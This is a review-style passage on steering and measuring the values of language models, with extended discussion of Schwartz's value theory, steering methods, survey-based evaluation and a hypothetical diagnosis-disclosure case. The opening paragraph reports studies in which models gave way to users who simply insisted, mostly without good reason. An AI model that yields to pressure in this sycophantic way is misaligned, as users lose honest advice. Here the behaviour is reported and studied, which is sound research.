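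Some researchers want a model to do three things in a conversation: admit that its view is one of several, point out when values conflict, and change its position only for a reason. To test this, they wrote prompts in which a user makes a claim involving values, then insists on it without new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's position in 73.2% of 198 cases, and GPT-4o did so in 81.4% of 100. When the models changed their position, human coders judged that Claude had a good reason in only 18.4% of cases and GPT-4o in only 11.2%.

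The researchers call the study illustrative, and newer models have since replaced the two it tested. A third of the prompts contained broadly correct claims, so moving towards the user may have improved the answers to them. The coders also had to count unclear cases as giving way to the user, which makes well-founded changes look rarer than they were. Even so, the objection exposes a gap in the three kinds of pluralism, because a list of reasonable answers is little use if the model abandons it as soon as the user pushes back.

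Suppose the assistant suggests asking the father first, and the daughter replies that she is sure he should hear everything at once. If she adds that he said so last year, the assistant has a good reason to change its advice. If she only repeats herself, it can accept that the decision belongs to her family and help her prepare for the conversation, while still saying that her father might want a choice.

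## Training a model on a theory of values

To make a model steerable, a developer has to describe the outlook it should adopt. Group labels predict individual views poorly, so many researchers describe an outlook by its value priorities instead. Most of them use Schwartz's list of values.

*Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) developed an early version of this idea. It treats Schwartz's ten values as the axes of a space in which every answer has a position. An answer gets +1 for a value it supports, −1 for one it opposes and 0 otherwise. A developer picks a target position and trains the model to give answers closer to it.

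Suppose the target for the daughter in the diagnosis case is +1 for benevolence, +1 for tradition and 0 for everything else. Advice to ask her father first might score +1 for benevolence and +1 for self-direction, which puts it 1.41 from the target. Advice to tell him plainly might score the same on those two but −1 for tradition, which puts it 2.24 away, so training would favour the advice to ask first.

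Yao and colleagues labelled 5,000 answers to 2,500 questions. GPT-4 labelled each answer five times with different prompts, and three people with master's degrees in psychology settled the cases where its labels disagreed most. The theory gave them named targets, so a developer can see which values a model is moving towards. But the questions came from attempts to provoke harmful answers (one asks what a hitman costs), so hedonism and stimulation rarely came up. The labels also don't record which values an answer prioritises, though priority is central to Schwartz's theory. An answer built around tradition that mentions kindness in passing gets +1 for both.

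### Describing values in the prompt

The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it what to value. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested how finely such instructions can steer ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took 32 values from four frameworks: Schwartz's theory, moral foundations theory, and lists of rights and duties. For each of 500 questions, they asked a model to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects one of these 32 values.

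They then had a judge model rank each answer among texts whose strength on that value they had already estimated. Direct ratings were too unstable. Different models gave the same text ratings with opposite signs 48% of the time, compared with 29% for ranking.

Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved far in both directions. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet moved little, especially when asked to reject benevolence or universalism. Such small shifts count as poor steerability here, though a developer might prefer a model that is hard to make unkind.

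Schwartz's theory was most useful for predicting what happens when a prompt names two values. Similar values combined roughly as requested, while opposed values traded off and one tended to dominate. When a prompt asked for five values at different strengths, the value with the highest requested strength dominated. Requests to reject a value mostly weakened it rather than reversing it. A detailed value profile in a prompt may therefore work more like an instruction to follow its top value.

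Kim and colleagues also used profiles to predict how 22 American demographic groups answer survey questions. Compared with prompts that only named the group, prompts with profiles raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. However, the researchers built the profiles from 5% of the survey data, so the profile prompts contained information about the groups' answers that the other prompts lacked. A comparison with prompts that included some of those answers directly would have shown whether the theory added anything.

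### Adding a direction to a model's activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In activation steering, researchers change these numbers while the model writes, without retraining it. If $h$ is the list at some layer, $v$ is a direction that represents a value, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the push, the new list is

$$\hat{h} = h + \lambda v$$

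The usual way to find $v$ is to run the model on pairs of texts, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't, and average the differences in its activations. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes adjusting the strength during a conversation, according to how far the activations already point in the chosen direction.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, use this method to produce answers that cover several views. Their system works as follows:

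1. A classifier picks the six values most relevant to the question from a pool of 31.
2. A small model, usually LLaMA3-8B, writes one comment for each of the six, steered towards that value alone.
3. A main model combines the comments into an overview, picks the one that fits a requested outlook, or uses them to estimate how a population would answer.

Steering each comment separately avoids pushing the model in opposite directions at once. One test measured what share of the relevant values each overview of a health dilemma covered. VISPA did best with five of the seven main models. With ChatGPT it covered 34.9%, compared with 26.7% for ChatGPT alone and 21.1% for Ethos, a method that prompts a model to play different people. Ethos did better than VISPA with both Qwen2.5 models. On more general questions, VISPA and Ethos scored almost the same on coverage (30.3% and 30.0%) and on adopting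 a requested outlook (37.3% and 37.7%), but VISPA matched the real spread of opinion more closely.

The pool is unusually broad, with Schwartz's ten values, six cultural dimensions, moral theories including Ubuntu and Confucianism, and face, karma, honour and spirituality. It also lists "toxicity" and "harmfulness", which hardly anyone considers good. Choosing values by relevance worked better than choosing six at random from the pool. This supports selecting values by relevance, but doesn't show which of the theories behind the pool helped.

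### Training on labelled answers, and a comparison

The third approach changes the model's weights. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared it with the other two on the same users and questions. They wrote 1,501 scenarios in which two of Schwartz's 19 values conflict, using a language model, and took 152 very different profiles from a representative survey of 959 Americans. Their method first decides which values to steer towards:

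1. The user fills in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and the researchers centre the scores, which gives $u_v$ for each value.
2. A language model rates how relevant each value is to the question, giving $r_v$ of 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The system multiplies the two and picks the two values with the highest products.

It can then name those values in the prompt, along with relevant values the user cares little about. Alternatively, it can add their directions to the activations or switch on an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each value. The researchers trained each adapter by direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers, one that strongly expressed the value and one that didn't.

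The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B. One language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated those ratings with the user's priorities. A second language model graded each answer's reasoning.

| Method | Correlation with user's priorities | Reasoning (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity in prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
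| Full profile in prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values in prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and selected values in prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic information was almost useless, and selecting a few relevant values worked better than listing all 19. But people noticed a much smaller change than the correlations suggest. When 51 participants rated how strongly answers expressed the selected values, prompting with those values raised the average by only 0.19 on a six-point scale. This test didn't include adapters, which might have done better. No one asked the owners of the 152 profiles whether the advice suited them.

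All the methods worked worst for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models' cautious, prosocial tendencies interfere, and note that these users are less well represented. Whether the poorer performance is unfair depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to seek promotion could reasonably complain if an assistant kept playing down ambition, but an assistant that resists helping someone dominate others may be behaving as it should.

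The diagnosis case has a different problem, because the questionnaire measures how much the daughter values her own freedom, and the freedom at stake is her father's. Suppose she scores +1.2 for caring, +0.5 for tradition and −0.6 for self-direction, and all three are fully relevant. The system would steer the model towards caring and tradition and tell it to play down self-direction.

Other training methods have also given promising results. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tested ways to have models reason before answering from a requested perspective. Prompting the models or training them on written explanations worked less well than rewarding them for reaching an answer that a program could check. This reward suits survey questions, where researchers know how a group answered, but the daughter's case has no known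 answer to check against.

### What else moves

Schwartz's theory implies that values depend on each other, so pushing a model towards one may shift the others. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this shift to overlap between the steering directions for different values. If two directions overlap by 0.7, pushing one unit along the first also pushes 0.7 along the second. The remedy is to push 1.96 along the first and −1.37 along the second, which gives a net push of one unit along the first and none along the second.

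They tested this on climate questions with a small Llama model. Without the correction, judges thought the steered answer stressed the requested value more than the unsteered answer did 55.2% of the time, and stressed the other values more 49.4% of the time. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%. The gap widened from about 6 points to 14, mostly because steered answers put less stress on the other values. Since 50% means no effect, steering only weakly increased the stress on the requested value in both cases.

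Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured the side effects of steering a model's values across all ten of Schwartz's values. They generated 264 everyday scenes from 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 narrower values, they wrote one action that expressed the value and one that suppressed it, for a total of 29,568 actions. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, judged the actions before and after being steered towards security or away from power, hedonism or stimulation.

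The *gain* is the average change in the target value. To calculate the *tax*, Chen and Shen record how much each value's score changes in each case, correlate these changes for every pair of values, and put the correlations in a table $R$. The overall tax is

$$\text{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}}$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations. The tax is high if values tend to move together, whether or not the movement is welcome. It doesn't measure how far they move on average. If steering lowered tradition by the same amount in every case, that shift would add nothing to the tax. Chen and Shen define a separate measure for average shifts, which divides each one by the gain.

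With prompts, gains ranged from −0.18 to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. A tax this low is possible only if the table leaves out each value's correlation with itself. In that case, the published formula implies typical correlations of about 0.03 to 0.05, which suggests that the values are very weakly coupled, although the paper describes them as entangled.

Chen and Shen also trained Qwen3-4B to value power less. They write that direct preference optimisation matched or exceeded the gains of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, but with a much higher tax. In their table, preference optimisation had a best gain of 0.125 with a tax of 0.131, and fine-tuning had a best gain of 0.029 with a tax of 0.112. Fine-tuning therefore had a slightly lower tax but barely changed the target value.

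They conclude that the shifts follow Schwartz's circle. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, often had the highest tax. But the tax measures how much a value took part in the shifts, so this doesn't show that neighbours rose together while opposites fell. Some of the strongest links in their diagrams join values that are far apart on the circle.

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested the circle more directly. It compared the angles between steering directions for 20 values, Schwartz's 19 plus objectivity, with the angles on an evenly spaced circle. In Qwen3.5-9B before instruction training, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.51 for methods based on differences between activations. It was only 0.03 to 0.12 for methods that adjust a direction until it produces the desired answers, though these steered the target value about as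 well. The activation-difference methods also had more predictable side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposed ones.

So models seem to have learned part of the circle. The match was weaker, at 0.20 to 0.33, in instruction-trained models, which are the ones people use. Some of the match may come from the data, since people who label an argument often give it several neighbouring values at once. The correlations fell when the researchers favoured examples with a single label, but the difference between the two kinds of method remained.

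Abootorabi and colleagues treat side effects along the circle as a sign of success, while Pan and colleagues try to remove them unless the user asks for them. The first approach suits simulating people, because people who value tradition tend to care less about novelty. Pan and colleagues' default is better for an assistant, because when the daughter asks for advice that respects her family's customs, she isn't asking the assistant to care less about her father's independence.

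In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) present COUPLE, a system that accounts for the dependence between values. It uses a causal model of how values affect each other and lead to behaviour. It then writes an answer for any profile of values by working out how an answer would change if the priorities behind it were different, which is called counterfactual reasoning. The researchers report better results than other methods on two datasets built on different value systems. Others can inspect a causal model's assumptions, but Schwartz's circle can't supply them because it describes correlations.

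### Do value-prompted models behave like people?

Psychologists want to know whether a model told to value power also behaves in other ways like people who value power. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) gave seven models short descriptions of Schwartz's values, one at a time, and then asked them more than five million questions. The questions covered the 40-item value questionnaire, personality, helpfulness, everyday behaviour and giving to charity.

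Maps of the models' answers to the value questionnaire scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for similarity to a map based on people, where 1 is a perfect match. The average score rose from 0.79 to 0.83 when the mixture of prompts reflected how many people put each value first. In that mixture, unprompted models represented the 53% of people who have no single dominant value.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompts came from the same theory as the questionnaire, and the models' training data probably included a good deal about both. The links between values and other behaviour are better evidence. The pattern of these links in the models correlated 0.59 on average with the pattern in humans. The correlation dropped to 0.42 when the researchers gave models a completed value questionnaire instead of a description, which matters for developers who plan to paste users' questionnaires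 into a prompt. All of the "behaviour" consisted of answers to questions, including choices about imaginary money.

### Training on a country's survey answers

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset drawn from the survey answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries. The answers come from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries.

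Using a distinction from Rokeach, they kept questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about how the world is or what respondents do in private. That left 41 of 59 groups of questions. For each respondent and group of questions, a language model wrote five realistic requests for advice, each with one answer that fitted the respondent's views and one that didn't. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

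The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries by direct preference optimisation. They tested the models on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a separate study of culture that surveyed middle managers in 62 societies. Training brought the models' scores closer to their countries' profiles, reducing the error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced the error by 1.4% to 6.3%.

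People noticed the difference too. In blind comparisons, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan chose which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They picked the trained model's answer over the original model's 66% of the time, though in Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, an existing set of human preferences, they picked it 57% of the time overall, which could also be chance. The evaluators saw only the questions on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, and an answer could seem typical to them because it matched a stereotype.

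The five trained models showed only about 18% as much variation as the five national profiles, compared with 30% for models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Much of the improvement may therefore be a shift away from the original model's default responses that was common to all five models. Testing the Indian model against Japan's profile would help settle this.

Even a perfect national model would give the daughter and her brother the same advice. Agarwal and colleagues reproduce respondents' views faithfully, including support for bribery or for giving men more right to jobs than women, and leave it to others to decide which of these views a model should express. Rokeach's distinction helped them find questions about values, but it doesn't determine which answers the model should give.

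### Would another list do as well?

These results show that researchers can steer models with Schwartz's values, but few researchers have tested whether his theory is the reason it works.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Schwartz's list of values with one extracted from text that models had written. They measured the extracted values in 33 models under 21 different prompts and grouped those that varied together into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. For training, they used human preference data to find a target profile for each list that was closer to the answers people preferred than to those they rejected. They report that the five factors aligned models, predicted their safety and fitted their answers better than Schwartz's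 values did.

Ye and colleagues derived the five factors from models' writing and then tested them on models, which gave the factors an advantage and may make them better for steering models. But the factors describe how models differ, so a developer can't use them to find which human values are missing. Pan and colleagues also departed from theory to suit their subject. They started with 12 candidates drawn from Schwartz and moral foundations theory and ended up with four: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to the future.

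Agarwal and colleagues compared survey answers with invented personas. With equal amounts of Indian data, the survey answers reduced the error by 18.1% and the personas by 7.0%. This is a good reason to ask real people about their values, whichever theory a developer prefers.

No one seems to have compared a theory of values with an arbitrary list of traits. A researcher could repeat Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment with 19 traits that no theory connects, such as formality or optimism, and have users rate themselves on those. If users liked the advice just as much, the benefit would come from personalisation in general. An even simpler check would be to give some users advice steered by a stranger's profile.

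### The anthropological gap

Schwartz's theory suits these methods because it comes with short definitions, a questionnaire and scores. Anthropological theories rarely offer any of these, and hardly anyone has trained a model on one. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) proposes a framework in which models would produce "thick outputs", answers that convey what an act means in its setting, but it reports no training results. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) reviews how thick description has been used with language models, mostly to evaluate systems and analyse texts. Edelman and colleagues suggest using formal theories of value to supervise a model's reasoning as well as its final answers, but developers have yet to try this at scale.

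VISPA's directions for face, karma and honour are a start, but each is averaged over many examples, so the honour direction represents honour as the same thing in every family. Thick description is meant to correct this kind of averaging. Schmer-Galunder similarly criticises attempts to fix stereotypes with more diverse data, which can still impose categories that ignore what they mean to the people described.

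Dumont's theory would be easier to try, because the relevance scores in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method already let a value count more in one setting than another. But the method uses a single classifier to score relevance for everyone, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. A developer could ask people from several communities which values apply when a relative is dying at home, which apply in a hospital, and which setting takes precedence when the two overlap. The daughter's family and her father's doctor might then get different relevance scores for the same question, even if they answered Schwartz's questionnaire identically.

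## Testing which values a model shows

Researchers often test a model's values with questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. Psychologists trust such a questionnaire if people give similar answers when they retake it, their answers relate to each other as the theory predicts, and their scores help predict what they do.

People meet these conditions only roughly, even on Schwartz's questionnaires, so a model's answers can be informative without meeting them perfectly. But a questionnaire that works on people may not work on a model, so researchers have to check each condition again for the model.

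### Do a model's answers stay the same?

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They changed only the format, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a model could look closer to one country than to another just because of the order of the options.

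They also had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. The two versions in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions.

People's answers also depend on the format, and Khan and colleagues didn't measure how much the same changes would affect those answers. Newer models have since replaced all five models they tested. Still, nobody should report a model's cultural leanings from a single version of a survey.

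Models also do badly when researchers ask them to answer as people from a particular country. When Khan and colleagues tested this with a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as the countries' human answers were from each other. An optimised prompt reduced this to about twice as far. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a different failure, in which models gave similar answers for every country, near the middle of the scale.

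### Do the answers have the expected structure?

Schwartz's circle describes how answers vary together across many people. To look for such structure in one model, researchers need many sets of answers from it. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got these by varying the situation. They combined four kinds of pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social rank) at five levels each, which gave 625 situations. They then put 242 World Values Survey questions to 106 models in each situation and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people.

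The World Values Survey doesn't report scores for Schwartz's ten values, so the researchers had to derive them from the answers. They used five language models to classify each question by which of the ten values it measured, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores for each value.

Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The models' answers also varied little. Nine of the 12 closed models whose profiles the paper lists, but only one of the ten open models, were closest to a type of person high in stimulation, power and self-direction. This type makes up about 10.5% of the human sample. Pressure changed the models' scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed their scores for universalism and benevolence.

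Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a value system of their own, but the method of converting questions into values makes the models' profiles hard to trust. All five language models used for the conversion assigned the question "how important friends are in your life" to stimulation and conformity. In Schwartz's theory, caring about people close to you counts as benevolence. The researchers treat a unanimous vote as grounds for high confidence, but models can all make the same mistake.

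The scoring also doesn't adjust for each respondent's average rating. About a quarter of the human sample belongs to a type that scores low on all ten values, which may be partly because these people tend to give low ratings.

Comparing a model with whole countries creates another problem. One opinionated person asked the same questions in 625 situations would probably also give answers that cluster tightly, some way from every national average. The resemblance between models from different companies is more striking, because it suggests that a user who switches assistants may get much the same outlook.

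### Do stated values predict actions?

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. The researchers combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 values from Schwartz's survey, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 actions in all. The researchers asked seven models whether they agreed with each value, and separately had them choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt.

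The models' choices contradicted their stated values in 14% to 19% of cases. The study's headline score, F1, makes this gap look much larger because it ignores every case in which a model both agreed with a value and chose the matching action, which happened in most cases. GPT-4o-mini got an F1 of 0.56 and GPT-3.5-turbo got 0.18, where 1 is perfect and random answers would get about 0.3. A model that agreed at random 75% of the time in both tasks would contradict itself in 37.5% of cases, so most of these models were far more consistent than chance.

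Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the actions. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% correct, so the error rate is not much below the rate of contradictions. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work in India but chose an action about delegating tasks and setting timelines for a team, which a manager could do without caring about power.

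A model that chooses a sentence about what "I" would do is still answering a kind of questionnaire. The daughter in the diagnosis case would learn more by asking an assistant to email her father and reading what it writes.

### Do consistent choices show that a model has values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that models have value systems because their choices are consistent. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted a utility score to each outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would make a quarter of such sets circular.

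Fitting a utility function to a model's choices doesn't show that the model has a single value, because the function can summarise choices that rest on several. The method also can't detect values that the model treats as incomparable, since the model has to answer "A" or "B". If the model always picks whichever option is listed first, combining its answers from both orders makes it look indifferent between the options.

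The forced choice matters most for one of the study's best-known results, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when Khan and colleagues used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added one, it chose neutral in every comparison among 11 countries.

They take this as a sign that GPT-4o values the lives equally, but it might instead have learned to avoid such comparisons. The small-improvement test could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model values the lives equally, adding one more life on either side should settle the choice. A leaning that appears only under pressure would still matter if a hospital used the model to rank patients and didn't allow ties.

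In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found the same consistency in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the incentive.

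| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The judges could clearly detect better work, so the first result is good evidence that these preferences don't motivate the models to write better. But people would want an assistant to translate equally well whichever charity benefits, so the models may simply have learned to do the job properly. Preferences may also affect advice more than effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A preference for honesty could therefore influence what an assistant tells the daughter to do, even if it doesn't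 affect how well the assistant writes.

### Errors in the measuring instruments

Many studies use a language model to decide which value a text expresses. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two other models had agreed on the correct label for each text, and at least one of two human annotators chose the same label for 95% of the texts. The 20 models in the main analysis put the correct value first 68.3% of the time and in their top three 89.2% of the time. Individual annotators chose the correct label 78.1% of the time and agreed with each other on 62.4% of the texts, so the task is hard for people too.

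About half of the models' errors confused neighbours on the circle, but many went mainly in one direction, which would bias a profile:

| Correct value | Models' answer | How often | How often in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

A judge with these habits would tend to misread a demand for equal treatment as kindness. In the diagnosis case, it might record that the daughter fears her relatives' disapproval when her motive is respect for her family's custom, and the two motives call for different advice.

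Schwartz's list may also suit models better than it suits people. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, took summaries of novels from 14 countries, translated each into 14 languages, and asked people and models for the moral of each story. They compared 588 morals from people with 392 from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When GPT-4o labelled the morals, 35.9% of the human ones fitted none of Schwartz's ten values, compared with 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini labelled them, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%.

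One person wrote "Fate always finds you", which is more a belief about life than a value. The models wrote about widely shared values such as security and benevolence more often than people did, and their morals varied less between languages. But readers preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people.

The two sets of labels differ too much for either to give a reliable estimate of how much Schwartz's list leaves out. Wu and Piper had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because those morals resembled AI writing, which may exaggerate the contrast. But the difference was in the same direction with both labelling models. A developer who checks a model only against Schwartz's list could find that everything the model says fits the list, and not notice what people would have said instead.

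### Testing for pluralism

A model's answers might express many values without the model accepting that other people's differ. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) tested this acceptance in four chatbots, with 120 runs in all, and compared them with 335 people. *The magic wand survey*, which the study used, has 12 short stories about two people who disagree, for example over gay marriage or whether to leave one's homeland for work. The chatbot says which person it identifies with and how important the issue is. It then rates two things from 1 to 5:

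- whether both people could be justified;
- whether it would use a magic wand that painlessly makes everyone think or act like the person it identifies with.

The chatbots were more willing than people to say that both sides could be justified. Overall, they were about as willing as people to leave the disagreement in place, but they were less willing on some moral issues. According to Israel National News, most of them would have chosen to end the disagreement over the death penalty. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most pluralist and ChatGPT 4o the least, though both are now old models.

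The gap between the two ratings matters because an assistant that calls every view legitimate might still push users towards its own. But a high score isn't always good. One story contrasts a professional thief with a man who pays for what he takes, and another is about excluding a religious minority from a swimming pool. A pluralist can believe in many values and still want everyone to stop stealing, so the results for each story are more informative than the total.

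The chatbots were also told to answer the survey without explanation. Tetlock rated how people reasoned when their values clashed, and a list of numbers can't show that reasoning.

### Testing the diagnosis case

A developer testing how an assistant handles the diagnosis case should decide in advance which changes to the case ought to affect its advice. The advice should depend on the father's wishes, and perhaps on the setting, but not on the order in which the daughter lists her options. Khan and colleagues recommend registering such plans before a study so that researchers can't pick the most convenient results.

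Suppose the developer writes the daughter's question in six wordings and four languages, with three versions of her father's stated wishes and two settings, home and hospital. That makes 144 prompts, and running each ten times gives 1,440 answers. Native speakers should check the translations, and people from several communities should label a sample of the answers, since a model's labels may be biased.

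Some of the wordings can test whether framing changes the model's answer. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) does this by changing how a dilemma describes the number of people a treatment would save. The developer could also change one fact in small steps, as *Incoherent Values?* (2026) does with the outcomes it asks models to compare. For example, the father might have a year, a month or a week to live. If the assistant recommends telling him when he has a year or a week left but not when he has a month, it should be able to give a reason.

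To compare advice with action, the developer can give the assistant a hospital letter that mentions the prognosis and have the daughter ask for a summary to send to her father. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the father has said | Advises telling him plainly | Lowest and highest across wordings | Puts the prognosis in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 5% to 60% | 80% |
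| He wants to know everything | 85% | 80% to 90% | 95% |
| He doesn't want to know | 5% | 0% to 10% | 70% |

This assistant's advice follows the father's wishes when they are known. When they aren't, the advice depends heavily on the wording, so reporting only the 25% would be misleading. The last row shows the most serious fault. The assistant almost never advises telling a father his prognosis when he doesn't want to know it, but it usually includes the prognosis in a summary meant for him. A questionnaire about honesty and kindness would probably not have revealed this.
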